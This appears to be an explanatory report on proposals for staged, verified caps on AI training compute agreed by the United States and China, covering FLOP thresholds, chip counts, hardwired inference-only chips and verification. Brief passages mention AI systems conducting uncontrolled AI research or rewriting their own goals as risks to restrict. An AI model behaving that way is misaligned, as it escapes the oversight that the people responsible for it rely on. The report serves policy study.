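# Staged, verified limits on AI training compute agreed by a few states

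## What a compute cap is and which states would have to agree

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). It can limit the number of calculations a developer uses to train a single AI model, the number of chips a state runs, or the number it makes. Several researchers in AI governance have proposed that a small group of states, centred on the United States and China, accept a cap and tighten it step by step as each state confirms that the others are complying, but no such agreement exists.

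Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the fuller drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and want to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until someone knows how to control it. They think a government could sign without sharing their fear of losing control of such AI, because a halt would also limit misuse, mass unemployment and military instability. They concede that the political will for such an agreement is missing.

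### How training uses computing power

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. At first the numbers are random and the predictions are useless. During training, a program runs the model on a passage, measures the error in its predictions, calculates how to change each parameter slightly to reduce that error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Later rounds of training reward the model for answers that pass a test, such as code that runs.

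All of this comes down to multiplying and adding. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is one such sum or product, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.) A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which gives two operations. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, which gives the other four.

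The rule can be applied to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its base model uses about 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole model, and later training rounds plausibly account for much of the difference.

Inference means running a model that has already been trained. It needs only two operations per parameter for each token, so R1 uses about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a thousand-token answer. Training R1 took as much compute as about fifty billion such answers. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a cap on training needs a way to tell from outside which one a data centre is doing.

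AI hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that computes as fast as one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the chips average 40% of that speed during training, a thousand H100s would take about four months to train a model on R1's scale. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues, would take about twenty years.

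R1 was never among the models trained with the most compute. Outside estimates put the training compute of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than a hundred times R1's total, and would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months on the same assumptions. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed "frontier" (most capable) models of 2026, so negotiators would be capping a quantity whose current maximum only the companies know.

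A limit on training compute would only loosely limit what AI can do, because better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can get from a given amount of compute. If, for illustration, better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could stay within an unchanged cap and train a model that would have taken eight times the cap at the start. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model's FLOP count then leaves out most of the work behind its abilities. Letting a finished model reason at length before it answers can also improve the result, with no extra training. No one knows how much training compute a dangerous model would take, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Their draft would restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs, because they doubt that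 a compute limit would work on its own.

Compute is a crude measure, but it is easier to police than algorithms, data or a model's abilities. An engineer can carry an algorithm across a border in her head, and datasets are easy to copy. Tests of a model's abilities come after training, when the model the parties wanted to prevent may already exist. Compute can be estimated before a training run begins, and frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that draw a lot of power and come from very few factories, so governments have some hope of checking how much is used.

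### Why a few states might be enough

The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. In 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Trump claimed a longer American lead, of a year or more, after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But even if both 2025 estimates are doubled, neither country can sustain a limit alone, and the two together still need some way to restrain developers elsewhere.

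The chip industry could give them one, because a handful of firms in six places make the parts and machines needed to produce advanced AI chips in quantity.

| Place | What its firms supply | What it could contribute or block |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading AI chip designs (Nvidia, AMD, Google), design software, chip-making tools | Access to the largest group of frontier developers; licences that decide where chips go |
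| Taiwan | TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI chips | Production records; the power to slow or stop output |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns | Control over who can build or expand a leading-edge factory |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors | A second point at which to limit or track output |
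| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers, coating machines | Control over materials and tools that factories need continuously |
| Germany | Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf the lasers, for ASML's machines | A hold on ASML's own output |

China is missing from the table because its role is different. It can bring in the second large group of developers, and if it stays out, the arrangement could become pointless for Washington. It also has a growing chip industry, with Huawei designing AI chips and SMIC fabricating them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips open to them under licence while they built out their own supply. He said they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent is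 an interested party, and if he overstates the American lead, foreign suppliers will lose their leverage over China sooner and a cap will depend more on Beijing's consent.

China can also put pressure on the suppliers. It suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

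The chip-making states face two further limits. Their control over supply covers only new chips, not the large stock already in data centres. And Taiwan matters most to production, but Beijing would find its participation the hardest to accept, because China claims the island and would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that named it as a state. An agreement would probably have to cover TSMC indirectly, perhaps through commercial contracts or American licensing.

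The "few states" are the United States and China, whose consent is indispensable, and a handful of suppliers whose cooperation makes the limit hard for others to evade. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow once those two agree, through persuasion, access to permitted AI services and, if necessary, sanctions. This seems plausible for countries that depend on imported chips, but it offers little guidance on how to get the United States and China to agree in the first place.

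### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The AI commitments most relevant here came from the Washington visit of 23 to 25 September. The White House published them in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Trump also argued for three-way arms control talks with Russia and China, according to the fact sheet, which does not link those talks to AI.

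China's State Council published a nearly identical passage that uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two side by side. According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Mint quoted the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but the two sides would need to settle it in a treaty that had to define which systems it covers.

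Neither text contains a limit of any kind, and the incident channel is unfinished. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September it was unclear what sort of incident would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. A compute cap would need this kind of reporting on a much larger scale, because a government can't vouch for chips or training runs that its companies haven't declared. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

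Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he warned against "illusions about the differences" between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

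Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions or any limit on development.

Bessent is the only source for the meeting's best-known result. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview he described the understanding much more broadly, as covering "any military decisions". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.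 Xi and President Biden set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pledges like these are weak evidence about whether either side would accept a cap, because they are easy to make and don't require either side to open anything to inspection or give up any hardware.

Trump has explicitly opposed slowing AI development. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. He evidently did not mean a freeze, since CBS News reported that he said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle"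 the technology, though VOA reported that he said at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it".

China's position is less clear. The government's texts from September and November discuss safety and human control but not the pace of development, so on that evidence the claim that China also opposes slowing rests on Trump's word. Some senior Chinese advisers have been more direct. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December (the date given by Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*), they rejected appeals from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier work. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals (The Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject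 Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Such restrictions would depend on what a system can do rather than on the amount of computation used to train it, which is what a compute cap limits. Gao and his colleagues were not speaking for the government, but negotiators should expect to meet this argument.

The same panellists did see room for cooperation through the dialogue and the incident channel. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

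To establish a working cap, the parties would have to choose what to limit and at what level. They would have to count the known chips, find any others, check what the declared chips are computing, and detect violations early enough to act on them. They would also have to agree on the order of the steps and who goes first, create bodies that can monitor compliance and make decisions, and settle in advance what happens if a party cheats or leaves, or if a state outside the agreement rapidly expands its own AI training.

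## Choosing what to cap and at what level

Negotiators have to decide what to cap before they can argue about the level. They could limit the FLOP used in a single training run, the number of AI chips a state has installed, the number of chips in one cluster, or the number of training-capable chips that factories make.

### Four things a cap can limit

| What the cap limits | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
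|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Large new models | Smaller runs, better algorithms, all inference | Monitoring inside data centres, which can expose commercial and military secrets |
| Installed chips | Growth in a state's total computing power | Any use of the permitted chips, including one huge run | Fewer AI services, idle or scrapped hardware |
| Cluster size | Fast training outside monitored sites | Slow runs spread over many small clusters | Owners of small clusters must register or move them |
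| Production of training-capable chips | Growth of the stock, and later the stock itself | Chips already in data centres | Lost sales and redesigned products |

A limit on training FLOP most directly targets what the parties want to prevent, and it lets them keep running their existing models. But satellite images can't show how many FLOP have been used. Because the same chips do both training and inference, inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

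Capping installed chips is a poor way to limit training, although chips are simpler to count. An H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the peak speed, so each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, or about 3.2 × 10²² in a year. This is two and a half times as fast as 16-bit training at 40% of peak. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could then put 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP into one year-long run, about six times the estimate for Grok 4. To prevent a run the size of Grok 4's within a year, the parties would have to limit each state to about 16,000 chips, which would close most AI services in both countries. A chip cap high enough for the industry to tolerate would slow growth, but limiting training would require another rule.

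Cluster limits work because chips in a training run must exchange data constantly, usually over very fast links. A developer can try to get around the limit by spreading a run over many small clusters. Scher and colleagues therefore count chips as one cluster if they share a site, if links of more than 25 gigabits a second connect them, or if they work together on a task. They also limit the cluster's combined memory to make it harder to split a run into small pieces.

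A production cap relies on the narrow supply chain for AI chips. ASML makes only about 60 extreme-ultraviolet machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI Breakout Time*. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the number in use falls if factories stop making replacements. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China could jointly limit annual output to replacements and modest growth, so that neither could stockpile chips before leaving the agreement.

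Two recent proposals would limit something other than compute. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to accept common limits based partly on perplexity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He gave no number for the initial limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better algorithms wouldn't erode such a limit, because it applies to the trained model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But developers learn a model's perplexity only as training proceeds, the figure depends on the test text, and later rounds of training can make a model much better at useful tasks without lowering its perplexity.

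The other proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, includes a minimum share of compute that companies must devote to inference for outside users. At 100% this amounts to a pause on training, and its proponents see it as a stopgap. The plan is for American companies, but two governments could adopt the same rule if each could check the other's compute shares.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

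Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies mainly on limits to run size and cluster size:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Below 10²², no one needs permission.
- Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, may use at most 10²³ FLOP if the model predates the agreement.
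- Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a declared facility under monitoring.

The proposal uses compute only as a proxy for a model's abilities, which no one can reliably predict before training. It sets the ban slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Because no one knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, the proposal errs toward a threshold that is too low rather than too high. The low threshold also leaves some margin for better algorithms.

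Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the 10²² threshold. A hobbyist would not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Reviewing the runs above it would also show inspectors how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute.

The post-training limit is meant for models whose parameters are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. A government can't stop people from running the published models, but Scher and colleagues think it can stop them from making large modifications.

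The cluster threshold fits the main ban fairly well, since sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but it fits the post-training limit badly. The same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in a tenth of that time, 73 days, so a small team could break that limit on hardware it doesn't have to declare. This breach would be more worrying than a small run from scratch because the team would be starting from a strong existing model.

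The proposal describes all these numbers as guesses, and it would let the agreement's technical body authorise larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Even so, a ban at 10²⁴, about 500 times below the estimate for Grok 4, would end general-purpose frontier training. Governments that only wanted to slow the race would choose a cap closer to 5 × 10²⁶ or above. The level also affects how easily someone could cheat.

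### A stricter cap takes fewer chips to break

The number of chips needed to break a cap in secret is the cap divided by the amount of computation one chip can do in the time available. The following arithmetic assumes that each chip runs at MIRI's rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, trains without interruption for a year, and costs about $31,000, MIRI's 2025 price.

| Cap on a training run | H100-equivalents that break it in a year | Rough cost of the chips |
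|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | $500 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | $10 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | $1 million |

A cheat willing to wait two years needs half as many chips as one who waits only a year. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100. A strict cap is therefore harder to verify than a loose one, because breaking it takes fewer chips. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. Test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, when they left underground nuclear explosions out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty because such tests were hard to detect.

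But the table makes strict caps look worse than they are, because breaking a low cap gains the cheat very little. A model trained from scratch with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be weaker than models anyone can already download. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that any judgement about verification has to start from how large a violation is worth worrying about. He estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, that would be more than 10²⁷ FLOP at MIRI's rate.

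On that view, a cap of 10²⁴ leaves a wide safety margin. Inspectors might miss a 32-chip violation, but they would have a good chance of finding the far larger project needed to pass Astra. Undetected small breaches could still damage relations between the parties, and the margin lasts only as long as dangerous training requires far more compute than the cap allows.

### Better algorithms and the case for restricting research

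Scher and colleagues take their figure for algorithmic progress from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance falls about threefold a year. The study's 95% interval is wide. It puts the time for the required compute to halve at 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year in January 2025. A rate of sixfold a year is above all these estimates, but they date from before AI systems did much AI research, and Pachocki warned in November that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

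If the parties want to hold the abilities of permitted models constant, they have to lower the cap at the same rate. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, the arithmetic for three years is:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after three years | Time for 16 H100-equivalents to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 months |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 4× | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | 11 days |
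| 6× | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |

At sixfold progress, the cap ends up below 10²² FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no report. The cluster threshold would have to fall too, and after a few more years inspectors would be trying to police ordinary computers. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it, so either government could end it by doing nothing.

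These rates might not persist under a cap. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and the benefits of some methods appear only in large runs. A ban would remove both the large runs and much of the commercial reason to improve them. No one knows how much progress would slow.

Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on algorithmic progress slowing down, so they would restrict algorithmic research. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady yearly gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of progress at once, and another jump like that could come with little warning. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning could succeed with far less hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is more tentative about restricting research and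 says limits may become necessary, depending on how capable AI already is.

The MIRI draft would restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. A research division would decide which restricted projects may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

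The draft concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and it might not work. A few people with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach, and the draft acknowledges that such small efforts would be hard to detect. Counting researchers also becomes less useful as AI systems take over more of the work. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors access to frontier companies' premises, code and internal messages so that they could check compliance with a ban on autonomous AI research. That could work inside large companies, but it would miss a small group elsewhere.

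The legal footing in the United States is also uncertain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have led the Supreme Court to decide whether that violates free speech, but the government dropped the case. Machine learning would be harder to contain than early nuclear physics because so much of it is already public. It would also be hard to draw the line between general methods and permitted applications, and a body that controlled that line would have a great deal of power over science.

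China has its own reason to object to a freeze on chip research. The freeze would stop Huawei and SMIC from catching up and keep China dependent on foreign suppliers for as long as the agreement lasted. China may find that harder to accept than the training limit.

The parties could probably do without most of these restrictions for a cap of two or three years if they started with a wide margin and lowered the threshold on a fixed schedule. Scher and colleagues think a halt of decades may be necessary, and it is hard to see how a compute limit could hold that long while research continued freely.

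### What a FLOP count misses

Even with fixed algorithms, the FLOP in a training run are an incomplete measure of what went into a model. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters towards the answers that scored well. Suppose the model generates ten answers of equal length for each one it is trained on. For every token it is trained on, generating the answers then takes 20 operations per parameter and updating the parameters takes six, so a rule that counted only the updates would miss 77% of the computation.

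The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, but it defines a run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and some may be discarded without being used to update the parameters. The parties would have to settle whether the compute used to generate those answers counts towards the cap. If it doesn't, a developer could do much of the work as "inference" and stay under the limit.

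Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, leaves a larger gap. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by an existing frontier model takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is a small fraction of the level the MIRI draft would ban, even if training the frontier model took 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Counting the frontier model's compute too would make almost any training on AI-written text illegal. A better safeguard is probably the draft's requirement that developers submit their data and methods for runs above 10²² FLOP, since inspectors could then refuse a run that copied a dangerous model.

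A training cap does not limit how long a finished model reasons or whether thousands of copies run on one problem. Scher and colleagues accept that if any existing model could do catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments would have to control inference too, with more intrusive measures. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. If Pachocki's warning about 2027 is right, that judgement may be out of date before anyone signs an agreement. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes restrictions on inference among the powers authorities might need, partly to prevent AI systems from doing uncontrolled AI research.

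### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, three of the co-authors, summarised the plan in a Mint op-ed. They think such a pause could last a decade or more if the United States and China both wanted it, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

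An inference-only chip is specialised for running models and restricts the operations needed to train them. Some designs could go further and run only models that have passed safety tests. The most rigid kind has a single model's parameters built into its circuits. The Canadian company Taalas already makes one, the HC1, which runs Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. Taalas claims it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, though AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that no independent tests had appeared.

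Model-specific chips are currently a risky purchase, because a new model can make them obsolete within months. AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, but analysts interviewed for Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* expected the chips to suit only large, stable workloads. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would make the chips more attractive, since the models would stop changing. This seems right, provided buyers believe the pause will last. Size is another obstacle. Taalas's HC1 holds 8 billion parameters on a chip of 815 square millimetres, so DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters in total, would need about 84 chips at the same density.

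The plan has one large advantage over a FLOP cap, which requires inspectors to keep watching a fleet of chips that could start training at any time. Under a hardwired pause, that fleet shrinks as old chips wear out or the parties retire them, so inspection gets easier each year. But the early years depend on the same checks as any other cap. The parties would have to find nearly all the existing training-capable chips, confirm that no one was using them for training, and monitor the factories. Fithian said the verification tools were still in development. He and his co-authors also warn that the companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists.

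Inference-only chips would not stop every route to better models. They could generate the practice answers for reinforcement learning, or the text for distillation, while a small number of hidden training chips updated the model. In the earlier example, generation accounted for 77% of the calculations. A chip with a fixed model is less useful for reinforcement learning because it can't take in the changed parameters after each round. But the HC1 has memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust the model's behaviour and could be trained elsewhere.

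The ten-year estimate looks optimistic if algorithms keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. An Astra-sized run of 10²⁷ FLOP would shrink to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100-equivalents could finish in twelve days. Even at 1.8-fold progress a year, about 90 H100-equivalents could finish the run in a year. Progress might slow sharply without large training runs, and the length of the pause in the op-ed depends on whether it does. Still, a ten-year pause would probably also need some limit on research, or much stricter control of small numbers of chips.

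### Equal or proportional limits

A limit on FLOP per run can be the same for every party. A limit on chips is harder to agree on because the parties start with very different numbers of them. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. An equal chip cap would make the United States give up far more than China, while a proportional one would lock in the American lead by treaty.

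The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set proportional limits. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio among the three largest navies was 5:5:3. The parties gave each other inventories of their ships, agreed to report replacements, and listed by name the ships they would scrap. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for caps set below what states already have.

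The Washington naval treaty stopped a battleship race for more than a decade. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. Navies put their money into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. The London treaty of 1930 fixed much of that problem, but many Japanese officers still resented the lower ratio. After failing to win parity, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, with a displacement nearly twice the old limit for a single ship.

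Japan left the treaty more because of its wider turn to expansion than because of the ratio, so the treaty doesn't prove that unequal caps always fail. But China would have good reason to see a fixed ratio as Japan did, particularly while its chip industry is growing. A ratio might also give the United States a smaller advantage than it expects. If the United States had five chips for every three in China, a training run that took American developers six months would take Chinese developers ten, assuming equal skill and chips of equal quality.

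An equal limit on training runs would therefore probably be easier to sign than a limit on total chips. The United States could keep more chips for inference without the agreement formally granting it a larger share, and China could keep adding chips for permitted uses. The parties might still need a ceiling on total chips to limit how quickly either could exceed the training limit if it broke the agreement. A ceiling that moved towards parity in stages would give China more reason to stay in the agreement than a permanent 5:3 ratio in favour of the United States.

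## Counting the chips and finding undeclared data centres

Whichever cap the parties choose, they need to know how many AI chips each side has and where those chips are. Inspectors can't verify a limit on installed chips without a count, and they can enforce a limit on training runs only at sites they know about.

### What each party would declare

Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to send the agreement's technical body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Each entry would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, since someone could otherwise repair them and use them elsewhere.

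Checking that the entries are correct is fairly simple. Inspectors count the chips on site, compare serial numbers and install cameras to check that no chips leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments could start this immediately if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Arms control offers good precedents. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their declared arms and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

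### Why a complete list is harder to prove

A visit to a declared site can't show that there are no undeclared sites. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large uranium enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other kinds of verification as caps get stricter. Inspectors can monitor known chips individually under any cap, and new chips come from a few factories, but a small hidden site looks like any other building.

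In principle, good records could replace much of the search. Nuclear inspectors compare the material a state should have with the material they find, and chip inspectors could do the same:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips certified as destroyed − chips declared

Any remainder would equal the undeclared stock only if the records were perfect, and the public records are far from perfect. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. (These are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch's estimate of the world stock in that unit is about 20 million.) Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is more than 60 times the 16,000 chips that could break a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If 5% of all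 chips had failed without anyone recording it, another million would be unaccounted for.

Inspectors also can't tell where chips are just from knowing who owns them. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that hold just 15% or so of the total, though it looked only for large, visible ones. Governments could locate a much larger share by requiring companies to disclose their records. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch, so inspectors could account for most American chips by questioning a handful of companies.

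### How many chips there are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Those shares of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 come to roughly 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China. An older dataset of large AI clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gives the United States 75% of computing performance and China 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because public information is limited.

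The most detailed estimate for China is the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026). It adds up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, bought from smugglers, made at home or rented abroad.

| H100-equivalents | Central estimate | 90% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
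| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Total available to China | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | ChinaTalk |

A colleague worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude. About 1.8 million of the total is inside China. According to a speech cited in a reader's comment under the article, China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is reasonably close to 1.8 million. But the difference of about 200,000 chips is still enough for a dozen undeclared clusters of 16,000 chips each.

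Any count also goes out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips in China a few months earlier. The parties would probably have to freeze or closely track new deliveries while they counted existing chips.

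### What Nvidia's sales figures miss

Nvidia knows who first bought its chips, but it doesn't always know where they ended up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute.

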